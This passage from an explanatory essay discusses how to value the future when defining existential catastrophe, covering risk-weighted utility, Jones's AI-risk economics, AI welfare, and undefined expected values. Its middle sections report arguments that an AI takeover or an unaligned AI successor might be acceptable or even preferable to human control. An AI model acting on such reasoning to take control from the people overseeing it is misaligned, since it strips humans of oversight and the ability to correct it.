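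Policy A still ranks above policy B with this amount of risk aversion. If the undamaged future is worth 100, policy A is worth 0.98² × 100, or about 96, while policy B is worth 90. With R(x) = x^n, policy B would come out ahead only if n were above 5.2.

CVaR(5%) is equivalent to the same formula with an R that stays at zero until the probability reaches 95%, then rises in a straight line to 1. Buchak doesn't allow such flat stretches, and this one is why CVaR gives the same answer for a 6% risk and a 50% risk. With R(x) = x², a future with a 6% chance of total loss is worth 88, and one with a 50% chance is worth 25.

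Pettigrew uses Buchak's theory to challenge the case for preventing extinction. He allows for futures worse than extinction and compares donations to two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to secure a long, happy future, while the Quiet End Foundation works towards a painless end to humanity. He measures value in years of extremely happy human life and sets ε at one in ten billion.

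| Future | Value | Probability now | Effect of Happy Future Fund | Effect of Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in a million | +3ε | −2ε |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^13 | almost 1 | +2ε | −2ε |
| Extinction within a century | 10^6 | 1 in a thousand | −6ε | +6ε |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in a billion | +ε | −2ε |

The Happy Future Fund slightly raises the chance of a miserable future because efforts to secure a long, happy future may make it long without making it happy. Pettigrew adds that safety researchers who imagine the worst uses of AI might show bad actors how to carry them out. The fund still has the highest expected utility because it adds three times as much probability to the best future as to the worst.

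With R(x) = x^1.5, however, extra probability for the best future counts for about a thousandth as much as extra probability for the worst. The ranking from best to worst is then the Quiet End Foundation, doing nothing, and the Happy Future Fund. Pettigrew states this result for exponents above 1.5, but with his numbers an exponent of 1.1 is enough.

The reversal depends heavily on those numbers. If the long, happy future had an even chance instead of one in a million, the exponent would have to exceed about 2.6 before the Happy Future Fund became worse than doing nothing. The reversal also requires a possible future worse than extinction. If extinction is the worst that can happen, risk aversion strengthens the case for preventing it. According to Pettigrew, Buchak used her theory in a 2019 lecture to argue that we should spend money first on averting extinction, then on improving people's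 health today, and only then on raising the chances of a wonderful distant future.

Pettigrew also argues that even people who aren't risk-averse may have to choose as if they were. He imagines eight hikers roped together. Five would accept a risk of serious injury to reach the summit, and three would not. Pettigrew thinks the leader, who can't consult them, should turn back. If we should give extra weight to cautious people when our choices might harm others, and most people are cautious, then morality may also require caution about the future. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, disagrees and argues that when other people's welfare is at stake, we should reject risk aversion and maximise their expected welfare.

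Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think the hikers case has a simpler explanation: people shouldn't expose others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how the patient feels about risk in general.

They add that future people's attitudes can't guide us if our choices determine who those people will be. Suppose a child you have in your twenties would hate risk and have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life. If you waited until your thirties, you would have a different child, who would love risk and be sure of a satisfactory life. Whichever child you have, you should have had the other one, judging by that child's attitude to risk.

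Risk-weighted expected utility can also count against waiting. In another example, civilisations on two planets have a 70% chance of becoming utopias and a 30% chance of becoming dystopias, with the same result on both. Someone with R(x) = x² considers this too risky and would rather end civilisation on both planets. If humanity waits, it has an even chance of developing the technology to reach the other planet and end civilisation there too. The formula gives −2 for ending our own civilisation now and −15.5 for waiting, even though waiting might remove the risk that makes extinction seem preferable.

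In a later version of the paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew says many readers will take the argument as a reason to reject its assumptions about value or ethics, but he remains agnostic.

Even someone who accepts those assumptions could avoid recommending extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that we can reduce the chance of a miserable future directly, for example by working to prevent permanent totalitarianism. If this moves probability from misery to a happy or middling future, it is better than moving the same probability to extinction, whatever our attitude to risk. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully. The more likely means include war and a reckless race to build advanced AI, which might disempower humanity without wiping it out.

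## Can the value of an economy run largely by AI be estimated?

Most of the examples so far have given a flourishing future an invented value, such as 100. If AI may end up doing most of the world's work, applying the definition requires an estimate of what such a future would be worth, because the loss is measured as a share of the future's expected value. Suppose a disaster kills people who are alive now, which removes 10 points of value whatever happens later. If the expected value of the future is 66, the disaster removes about 15% of it. If AI makes the future twice as valuable, the expected value is 132 and the same disaster removes less than 8%.

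The effect is different for an event that prevents the good future. In the three-futures example, doubling the value of flourishing from 100 to 200 raises expected value to 126. The AI-backed dictatorship then lowers it to 27, so the share of expected value lost rises from 67% to 79%. Anyone who underestimates what AI could do for us will therefore give deaths today too much weight relative to losing the good future.

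### Prices and new products

GDP adds up goods and services at their market prices, which makes it hard to interpret when AI causes some prices to collapse. Suppose people buy 100 units of software at $10 each and 100 hours of personal care at $10 an hour. AI then cuts the price of software to 10 cents and people use 10,000 units, while nothing changes in personal care. Total spending is $2,000 before and after, which looks like no growth. If we value output at the old prices, it has risen from $2,000 to $101,000, or about fiftyfold. At the new prices, it has roughly doubled, from $1,010 to $2,000.

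Statisticians often take the geometric mean of two such figures, which here gives tenfold growth. This is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't measure how much better people's lives are. The ten-thousandth unit of software is worth only about 10 cents to its buyer.

New products are even harder to value, because they have no old price to compare with. If AI helps develop a cure for a previously untreatable cancer, sales of the drug count towards GDP. But patients might have been willing to pay many times the market price to stay alive, and GDP leaves out the difference, which economists call consumer surplus.

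The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, about six times the roughly $40,000 that a person consumes in it. Consumption figures value everything at what the last dollar of spending is worth to us, whereas the value of a year of life also includes the extra worth of the food, shelter and medicine we would give up last.

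### Who gets the output?

Total output also doesn't show who benefits. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60 of them as wages. AI raises output to 1,000 units but does so much of the work that the workers' share falls to 5%. They now receive 50 units, so wages have fallen by a sixth while output has grown tenfold. The rest goes to the owners of AI and other capital unless governments redistribute it. Some of it may never reach a person, because an economy run by AI could spend much of its output on building more chips, power stations and data centres.

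Jones's models leave these problems out. *The A.I. Dilemma* assumes that everybody has the same consumption. The later *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses a single representative person whose income may grow rapidly because of AI, and does not model wages separately. The results therefore apply to a society that shares the gains equally, which is an optimistic assumption about advanced AI.

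### Are the AI systems welfare subjects?

Economists count what a machine produces but not its welfare, which is reasonable for machines like tractors that have none. But if some AI systems do have welfare, most of the value in an AI economy could lie in how well those systems' lives go.

Bostrom calculated that the reachable universe could support at least 10^34 years of biological human life, or at least 10^54 years of subjective life if future minds run mainly on computers. The second figure is 10^20 times the first, but it matters only if those minds are welfare subjects.

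Suppose an economy contains 10 billion people, each with a life worth 1 unit a year, and a trillion AI systems. If there is a 1% chance that the AI systems have lives as good as ours, and otherwise they feel nothing, they add 10 billion units in expectation and double the value of the economy. If the 1% chance is instead that their lives are as bad as ours are good, they subtract 10 billion units and the expected value is zero, though GDP could be the same in both cases.

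Greaves thinks humans are special among Earth's species because we have a high capacity for well-being and the intelligence to support large populations at high standards of living. AI systems might have the intelligence without the capacity for well-being, but they could still create many beings with good lives, as in her example of a takeover that need not be a catastrophe. So to estimate the value of an AI economy, we would have to know both what the AI systems feel and what they would choose to create.

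### How good would an unaligned AI future be?

Christiano also separates these two questions. An AI system could deserve kind treatment and still be a terrible choice to run the universe. He worries that compassionate people will go from believing we should care about the welfare of AI to believing we should be happy with whatever AI chooses to do.

He calls an unaligned AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth 100, a good successor must be worth more than 90. He guessed that unaligned AI flourishing by its own standards would recover 25% of the expected value lost by failing to align it, but said further thought could lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90%.

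Whether an AI takeover is an existential catastrophe depends on where in this range the value falls. Suppose that before the takeover, people were certain to get aligned AI, so the expected value was 100. If the AI that takes over is worth 25, 75% of the expected value is lost, which exceeds a threshold of 50% but not one of 90%. If it is worth zero, the takeover is a catastrophe at both thresholds, and if it is worth more than 90, at neither.

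Christiano thinks people are too quick to assume that AI would do something worthwhile with the universe. They think of AI as humanity's children, but he thinks comparing it to corporations is just as accurate. For example, an automated PepsiCo might spread through space while maximising some strange version of profit.

He nonetheless believes that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. He supports this with a thought experiment he admits is implausible. Suppose we simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation, test whether its members are kind, and hand our world over to them if they are. If every kind civilisation did the same, they would in effect exchange planets, which seems better for all of them than each taking a 10% risk of extinction. Even so, he would much rather build aligned AI, because it would leave us free to think longer and change our minds.

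Readers replied that unaligned AI could also be worse than extinction. An AI indifferent to suffering might build huge numbers of subsystems that feel pain, if that were the most efficient way to make them work. Another reader pointed out that other intelligent life might arise in the parts of the universe that AI could reach. If so, an AI that expanded everywhere and had no moral value would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed only humans.

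Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, is much more optimistic. He argues that even an AI with a pointless goal could enjoy achieving it, just as a person can enjoy owning a luxury watch. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, so it may not be rare. He also expects AI trained largely on human writing to acquire many human ideas about what is valuable.

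Barnett also doubts that people would use aligned AI to create as much welfare as possible. Few people are total utilitarians, and he expects most to spend their new wealth on themselves and their families. Whether the AI workers were conscious would then depend mainly on whether conscious workers were more efficient, and that would be similar in aligned and unaligned futures. He concludes that alignment may be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian, although it is clearly valuable for people alive now.

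This conclusion holds only if almost no humans or AIs deliberately try to create good lives, or if humans and AIs do so to about the same extent. Suppose ordinary production creates 1 unit of welfare per unit of resources, while deliberately trying to create good lives produces 100. If people devoted 5% of their resources to creating good lives and the rest to ordinary production, total welfare would be almost six times as high as if they devoted everything to ordinary production. A small difference in what humans and AIs care about could therefore make one future worth several times as much as the other, even if the two were otherwise alike.

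One commenter on Barnett's post made a different objection, that total utilitarians should support alignment because humans who stay in control can still decide later to let AI spread. Barnett replied that this gives human values an unjustified special status. The option of deciding later is worth less if future people would never use it well, but it still seems worth something.

Another commenter thought AI systems would spend far more time producing than consuming, so their experiences at work would matter most. Pain might be too crude to be useful to an intelligent system, but fear and stress might not be. In that case, an economy could produce everything its customers wanted while making its workforce miserable. Bradley and Saad argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2024) that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to avoid both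 losing control of them and mistreating them.

Other writers disagree just as widely about who should be in charge. MacAskill describes a prevailing approach that treats misaligned AI takeover, like extinction, as a future of roughly zero value. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expects that a takeover would probably make the future much less good, even if humans survived. But Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, finds it plausible that future AI systems would live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human. An article in Forethought's newsletter argues for handing decisions to philosophically reflective AI, because such systems would be less likely than humans to make terrible moral mistakes. These arguments concern AI systems that don't exist yet, and none provides a measured value for the denominator.

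### How much better is a richer life?

Even if we ignore the welfare of AI systems and assume that everyone shares equally in the new wealth, we still need to know how much better life becomes as people grow richer. Economists describe this relationship with a utility function. The flatter the function becomes at high levels of consumption, the less value AI can add by making people richer.

We can illustrate this with a single period in which AI multiplies everyone's consumption but might first kill everybody. Let c be consumption compared with today, so that c = 1 now, and give death a utility of 0. Following Jones, we value life today at six times consumption. Two functions that fit this figure are

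log utility: u(c) = 6 + ln c

relative risk aversion of 2: u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Relative risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With log utility, which has a relative risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds about 0.69 to utility. If relative risk aversion is 2, utility has a ceiling of 7, and each doubling halves the remaining distance to it.

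The AI is worth using if (1 − risk) × u(c) is greater than today's utility of 6, so the break-even risk of extinction is 1 − 6/u(c). If consumption rises tenfold, log utility is about 8.3 and the break-even risk is 28%. With a relative risk aversion of 2, utility is 6.9 and the break-even risk is 13%. The next table also includes a relative risk aversion of 3, for which the utility function is 6.5 − 1/(2c²).

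| Consumption compared with today | Log utility | Relative risk aversion of 2 | Relative risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Ten times | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| A hundred times | 43% | 14% | 8% |
| Unlimited | Approaches 100% | About 14% | About 8% |

With a relative risk aversion of 2, unlimited wealth would make a year of life only one sixth better than it is today, since utility could rise from 6 to at most 7. AI could then double the value of the future only by lengthening lives, increasing the population or creating new kinds of beings whose welfare counts. With log utility, greater consumption could double the value of a year of life, but it would have to rise about four hundredfold.

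Sharing the gains unequally reduces their value under either function. Suppose total consumption rises tenfold but one person in ten receives the whole increase. With log utility, this produces about 20% of the benefit of an equal division, and with a relative risk aversion of 2 it produces about 11%.

All three functions assign exactly the same value to life today and to a small rise in consumption. They diverge at the levels of wealth that matter for an AI economy, which few or no people have ever experienced. We can study how people trade money against danger now, but we have to extrapolate from that to a world a hundred times as rich.

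### Jones's thresholds

Jones builds two models of this trade-off. In the simpler one, running advanced AI for a year raises consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. A year of life is currently worth six times a year's consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. But as people grow richer, they have more to lose by dying. Society should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

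With log utility, that point comes after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times as high and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. With a relative risk aversion of 2, it comes after only four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% even in the first year, which exceeds the 10% gain, so society should never start. Jones made up the 1% and 2% figures to illustrate this sensitivity.

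In his second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. If everyone survives, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of the usual 2%, or immediately becomes infinite, which he calls a singularity. AI might also cut the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the greatest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

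| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For a relative risk aversion of 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%, half the limit in the one-period illustration. The limit is lower because people would grow richer without AI too. At 2% growth a year, they would eventually come close to the ceiling, so AI mostly brings those gains forward.

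Longer lives change the answer much more than greater wealth does. Extra years of life don't lose value the way additional consumption does. They also directly offset the danger from AI, because someone who might die of cancer or be killed by AI cares about the total chance of dying.

Jones also considers people who give more weight to the distant future. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't reduce mortality, the acceptable risk at a relative risk aversion of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears. But if AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. In a simpler example, he keeps the number of births constant and doubles each person's lifespan. The population then doubles, so a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50%.

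A comment in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* argues that the paper misses the true arguments against extinction and therefore greatly overvalues options that risk it. This criticism is fair to the first model, where the number of future people cancels out because each of them would share in both the gains and the danger. It is less fair to the second, where the acceptable risk falls towards zero unless AI also lengthens lives. Jones notes that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk than his figures suggest.

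Barnett uses Jones's results to argue against delaying AI. He thinks a long delay would probably harm people alive today if the risk of extinction or something similarly bad is below one in three. That threshold is close to Jones's result for log utility, but with a relative risk aversion of 2 or 3, Jones's acceptable risks come near it only if AI also halves mortality. Some people find such medical progress speculative. Barnett replies that AI powerful enough to kill everyone should be powerful enough to extend lives. That is plausible, but curing the diseases of old age might take longer than causing a disaster.

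The acceptable risk also depends on who is choosing. With a relative risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 times their consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 times their consumption to someone who consumes double the average. If AI offers 10% growth at a 2% annual risk, the poorer person should accept, while the richer one should refuse even if the risk were halved. In *What point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise*, published by the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Jones warns that the entrepreneurs designing AI may be more tolerant of risk than the average person.

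### Paying to reduce the risk

A government can decide how much to spend on AI safety without estimating the value of an AI economy. Jones starts from the value of a life that American government agencies use when they set safety policies, roughly $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

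The amount worth spending also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction from AI over the next ten years is 1%, and no amount of spending could remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would reduce the risk to 0.75%. A 40-year-old will have about 30 years left when the danger arrives, and Jones values those years at about 120 times annual consumption. Removing half of a 1% risk to them is therefore worth 60% of a year's GDP. His rough formula subtracts 20 percentage points because the spending is only partly effective, which suggests spending 40% of GDP every year.

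The full model gives spending of 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. The rough formula leaves out two effects that matter when spending is this large: each further dollar removes less risk, and giving up consumption becomes more painful the more people have already given up.

Nobody knows the true values of these inputs, so Jones runs the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The initial risk, for example, ranges from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year and is at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In 33% of the runs, the best choice is to spend nothing, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. In slides from August 2025, Jones says it is easy to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion.

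These figures count only people alive today. If Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population, with each life valued at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, the best level of spending in his main case rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Adding every later generation, or the AI systems themselves, would require estimates of population, welfare and moral status that his calculation for people alive today does not need.

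## Does the future have a well-defined expected value?

Even someone who knew the value and probability of every possible future might not be able to calculate an expected value, because the sum of the values weighted by their probabilities might have no definite total. Hayden Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that this may be true of the real future.

His problem arises for people who accept that a life matters equally whenever and wherever someone lives it, that the value of a future is the sum of the value of the lives in it, and that the best option is the one with the highest expected value. Every outcome in his examples has a finite value, so the problem doesn't require infinitely good or bad outcomes.

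### Two games with no expected value

In the Pasadena game, you toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the outcome is worth 2^n ÷ n when n is odd and −2^n ÷ n when n is even.

| First heads | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Toss 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| Toss 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| Toss 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |

The expected value should be the sum of the last column, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on forever. Added in this order, the terms give a running total that approaches about 0.69. If we add two positive terms for every negative one, the running total of the same terms approaches about 1.04.

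We can get any total by reordering the terms, because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. To reach 10, we add positive terms until the sum passes 10, then negative terms until it drops below 10, and keep alternating. The terms shrink toward zero, so the sum settles at 10. Nothing about the game makes one order correct, so it has no expected value.

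The Agnesi game, also known as the Cauchy distribution, can produce any value v, with probability density

p(v) = 1 ÷ (π(1 + v²))

The curve is symmetric around zero and looks a little like a bell curve, but extreme values are far more likely. Values between 0 and N contribute ln(1 + N²)/(2π) to the expected value, an amount that grows without limit as N increases. The contribution from the negative half falls without limit in the same way. Whether the two halves cancel out depends on where we cut off the curve. The total is 0 if we cut it off at −N and N, but approaches about 0.22 as N increases if we cut it off at −N and 2N.

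### Is the real future like this?

Wilkinson's simpler argument is that somebody might one day play such a game with moral value at stake, and any probability of this above zero leaves the expected value of the whole future undefined. He doesn't find the argument conclusive. Perhaps we know that nobody will ever play, because the laws of physics rule it out. And even if it would be overconfident to rule out any particular amount of value, we needn't give every imaginable gamble a probability above zero.

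His more persuasive argument starts from a date beyond which we have no specific evidence about what will happen, perhaps in a thousand years or a billion. Suppose life survives until then and spreads into separate clusters, such as distant galaxies. The expansion of the universe eventually carries these so far apart that a disaster in one can't affect another. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, much as animals in a population die or reproduce. The total value depends on the combined number of years the clusters last and on whether life in them is good or bad.

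Wilkinson assumes that clusters found new ones at least as fast as they die out, and at first that good and bad are equally likely. He approximates the result with what he calls the Aquila game:

p(v) = a ÷ (b + |v|^1.5)

Here a and b are positive constants. Extreme values are even more likely than in the Agnesi game, and both halves are again infinite.

The assumption about growth is weaker than it looks. Suppose each cluster has a 1% chance of dying out each century. If its chance of founding a new cluster is 0.9% per century, one cluster and its descendants last a total of 1,000 cluster-centuries on average. At 0.99% the average is 10,000, and at 0.999% it is 100,000. We may be sure that clusters die out faster than they reproduce but not know by how much. If our uncertainty about the gap is spread evenly down to zero, the overall average is infinite.

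One objection Wilkinson considers is that some exotic physical event might destroy every cluster at once. But unless we are certain that such events are possible, there is some probability that the clusters are independent. Another objection is that good futures may be more likely than bad ones, since people generally try to make their descendants happy. This gives a "Skewed Aquila game", whose positive half is heavier, but both halves are still infinite.

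His replies rely on the fact that we can't be certain the model is wrong. A one in a trillion chance that it is right causes the same problem as an even chance. One could take this as a reason to doubt expected value theory rather than as a discovery about the future.

### Which comparisons survive?

If expected value were the only way to compare options, Wilkinson's conclusion would be absurd. Saving a child's life without affecting the distant future would be no better than letting the child die, and two breakfast cereals with the same effects wouldn't be equally good. He therefore tests several extensions of expected value theory on these cases and on others in which someone improves the distant future, reduces the risk of extinction, or does several of these at once.

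Under Weak Expectation Theory, an option's value is the average payoff from playing it a huge number of times. The theory fails every test because the average payoff of the Aquila game doesn't converge as the number of plays grows. Relative Expectation Theory compares two options by lining up their outcomes from worst to best and averaging the difference at each point. If saving a child adds the same value at every point, saving the child is better by that amount. But extinction is worth zero at every point, so comparing survival with extinction means averaging the Aquila game, and the theory therefore can't compare options that change the risk of extinction.

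Wilkinson prefers Invariant Value Theory. It ignores the best and worst outcomes, each with a total probability of ε, and adds up what remains. The value of an option, O, is the number this sum approaches as ε shrinks:

IV(O) = lim (ε→0) ∫ from ε to 1−ε of v(P) dP

Here v(P) is the value a fraction P of the way from the worst outcome to the best. The Aquila game is worth zero, as its symmetry suggests. Wilkinson can rank the options in all his test cases by applying the same cuts to the differences between two options.

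A drawback of Wilkinson's theory is that it violates a principle called Independence, which holds that if A is at least as good as B, this remains true when we mix each of them with the same chance of C. Wilkinson argues that any theory that keeps Independence here must give up some other very plausible condition. His theory also implies that if the future is skewed towards good outcomes, any increase, however small, in the chance that it happens at all is better than any finite benefit today. He suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory has this implication.

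### What happens to the lost share?

Wilkinson doesn't discuss definitions of catastrophe, so applying his argument to them is an inference. Greaves's formula divides one difference between expected values by another. If the expected value of the future is undefined, so is any share of it, and we can't use a threshold to determine whether an event is an existential catastrophe.

Invariant Value Theory can still rank futures, for example by placing an AI-backed dictatorship below continued freedom. But if the dictatorship and extinction both cause infinite losses, we can't express one loss as a share of the other by dividing them.

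We might try to recover a share by cutting off the extreme outcomes before dividing. Suppose the future is a Skewed Aquila game that favours good outcomes, extinction is worth zero, and an event halves humanity's chance of surviving to have that future. If we cut off values above N and below −N, the lost share approaches 50% as N grows. If we instead cut off equal amounts of probability at each end, as Invariant Value Theory does, the lost share approaches 75% as those amounts shrink, because the same cut removes a larger part of the futures in which people survive when survival is less likely. With a threshold of 60%, only the second rule makes the event a catastrophe, so the definition would need to specify a rule for cutting off extremes as well as a threshold.

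### Ways to keep the expected value finite

We could count only what happens before a fixed date. The expected value then exists if there is a limit to how many beings can live before that date. But with a cutoff of 1,000 years, a dictatorship that lasts 1,000 years would count as exactly as bad as a permanent one.

Discounting gives less weight to later lives. At 1% a year, a life lived 1,000 years from now counts about one 21,000th as much as a life today, so discounting abandons the idea that lives matter equally whenever they occur. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an infinite world*, consider discounting as a response to the related problem of infinite value. They note that it makes a view much less supportive of longtermism, the idea that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future. Even with discounting, total value is still infinite if value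 grows faster than the discount rate.

Another option is a risk-sensitive theory that replaces value with a utility that grows more slowly as outcomes become more extreme. For the Aquila game, taking the cube root of each value is enough to make the expectation well defined. But a future with a thousandth of the value of a flourishing one then has a tenth of its utility, so an event that replaced a guaranteed flourishing future with this one would have a lost share of 90% instead of 99.9%. The choice of zero point, which makes no difference in Greaves's formula, would also affect the result. Wilkinson objects that we'd be choosing an attitude to risk just to get a well-defined expectation. Conditional value at risk doesn't solve the problem, since the average of the worst 5% of the Aquila game is infinitely bad.

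Finally, we could set an upper and lower limit on how good or bad a future can be. This always gives a finite expected value, but near the upper limit, another billion happy lives add almost nothing. We would also have to turn down some tiny chances of vastly more good lives. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that refusing such gambles has strange consequences, including rankings that depend on events in ancient Egypt. If total value has a limit, the happiness of ancient Egyptians affects how close we are to it. The expected value would also depend heavily on where we set the limit. In the Aquila game, raising it a hundredfold makes the positive half about ten times as large.

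### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found a similar dependence on a limit when he studied climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asks how much consumption people should give up today for one more guaranteed unit in the future. Under fairly standard assumptions, the answer can be infinite, a result known as his dismal theorem.

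Let y be the natural logarithm of future consumption divided by today's, and η be relative risk aversion. An extra unit of future consumption is then worth e^(−ηy) times as much as an extra unit today, before discounting. If η is 2, the extra unit is worth 100 times as much when consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen to a hundredth.

If y follows a bell curve whose spread we know, the probability of a collapse shrinks faster than the value of an extra unit rises, and the answer is finite. But we have to estimate the spread from limited data. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a Student-t distribution, in which extreme outcomes are much more likely.

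Suppose that doubling y makes an extreme outcome about a thousand times less likely. Cutting consumption from a hundredth of today's level to a ten-thousandth doubles y, but makes an extra unit of consumption 10,000 times as valuable. Doubling y again makes that unit another 100 million times as valuable, while the probability falls by another factor of a thousand. The worst outcomes therefore dominate the calculation, and the total is infinite. More data makes extreme outcomes less likely, but no finite amount of data makes the total finite. Ordinary discounting doesn't help, because it only multiplies an infinite total by a constant.

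No society can pay an infinite amount, so Weitzman makes the answer finite by adding a limit that resembles the value of a statistical life but applies to the end of civilisation. He accepts that his answer depends heavily on this limit, which is presumably very large and can't be determined from any data. Jones's models avoid the problem by treating death as a finite loss.

Weitzman's problem arises from how desperately people need consumption when they have almost none, rather than from how many people might live, as Wilkinson's does. A limit on the harm to people alive today could solve Weitzman's problem without solving Wilkinson's.

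### When the expected value exists but nobody knows it

Even if the expected value is finite, we may have no idea what it is. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, gives the example of a driver who might run over the future founder of a world government. But the driver might just as easily run over the founder's chief opponent, and the government might have been bad anyway. Philosophers call this kind of ignorance about the long-run effects of our actions cluelessness.

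If we have no reason to think one of these outcomes is more likely than the other, we can treat them as cancelling out. This is harder to justify when we have good reasons on both sides. Slowing down AI development might give researchers time to make AI safe, or it might let a more reckless government take the lead. Both effects could be enormous, and we may not know which is larger.

Some longtermists hope that preventing extinction is an exception, because we can identify dangers now and be reasonably confident that the future is worth preserving. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, questions this confidence. It cites Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of expert political forecasts fell towards chance within five years. Estimates of the future's value assume that people will have good lives for at least 100 million years. The preprint argues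 that if we know nothing about whether the distant future will be good or bad, we should give each a probability of 50%. The expected value then falls from 10^28 to zero, so the share of it lost in a catastrophe is undefined.

Exactly 50% is a very precise probability to assign to a good future if we know nothing about it. If the future is worth either 10^28 or −10^28, raising the probability of the good outcome from 50% to 51% raises the expected value from zero to 2 × 10^26. Wilkinson thinks that future civilisations are more likely to aim for happiness than misery, and that better technology will help them succeed. This seems a reasonable case for putting the probability above 50% for humans, but a weaker one for animals and AI systems, whose welfare people might ignore.

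The lost share can also be easier to know than the expected value, because multiplying the values of all possible futures by the same number doesn't change the share. We therefore need to know how good each possible future is compared with the others, but not how large the future is.

### Thorstad's case for a smaller future

Thorstad also argues that people who think existential risk is high should expect the future to contain much less value. His simplest model, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), assumes that every century is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

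v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. If it's 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

On this model, halving the risk in the present century is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The reduction in probability is ten times smaller in the second case, but the future it protects is ten times longer. Thorstad also considers a case where successive centuries grow steadily more valuable. Reducing risk is then worth more, but high background risk counts against it even more strongly.

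Extinction still destroys 100% of expected value in all these cases. For disasters from which people recover, the share lost varies from case to case. Suppose a disaster destroys as much value as half a century of human life holds and has no lasting effects. The table includes cases where risk starts at 20% a century and later falls to 0.1%.

| Risk of extinction per century | Value of the future, in centuries | Lost share |
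|---|---|---|
| Always 20% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 20% for 50 centuries, then 0.1% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 20% for 10 centuries, then 0.1% | 111 | 0.45% |
| 20% for 2 centuries, then 0.1% | 641 | 0.08% |
| Always 0.1% | 999 | 0.05% |

Thorstad applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives. With a 20% risk each century, the expected number falls to about 4 billion. The 50 million deaths in the invented pandemic are five parts in a billion of Bostrom's total, but more than 1% of this smaller one. Low birth rates could also reduce the number of future lives. Thorstad cites a projection that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without extinction risk. He adds that populations of digital minds might grow much larger if someone programmed them to value expansion.

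The table shows why the "time of perils" hypothesis, the idea that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, matters so much. Thorstad doubts it, because people who think risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Humanity may become wiser, but he has seen no detailed account of how this would reduce risk by the enormous factor required. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but an AI system that had taken over the Earth could probably defeat a few colonists on Mars too.

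Thorstad also considers a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which consumption creates danger, but richer societies eventually spend enough on safety to drive risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the greatest dangers probably come from technology, and that research meant to make us safer can create new risks. For example, methods for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also direct them towards it.

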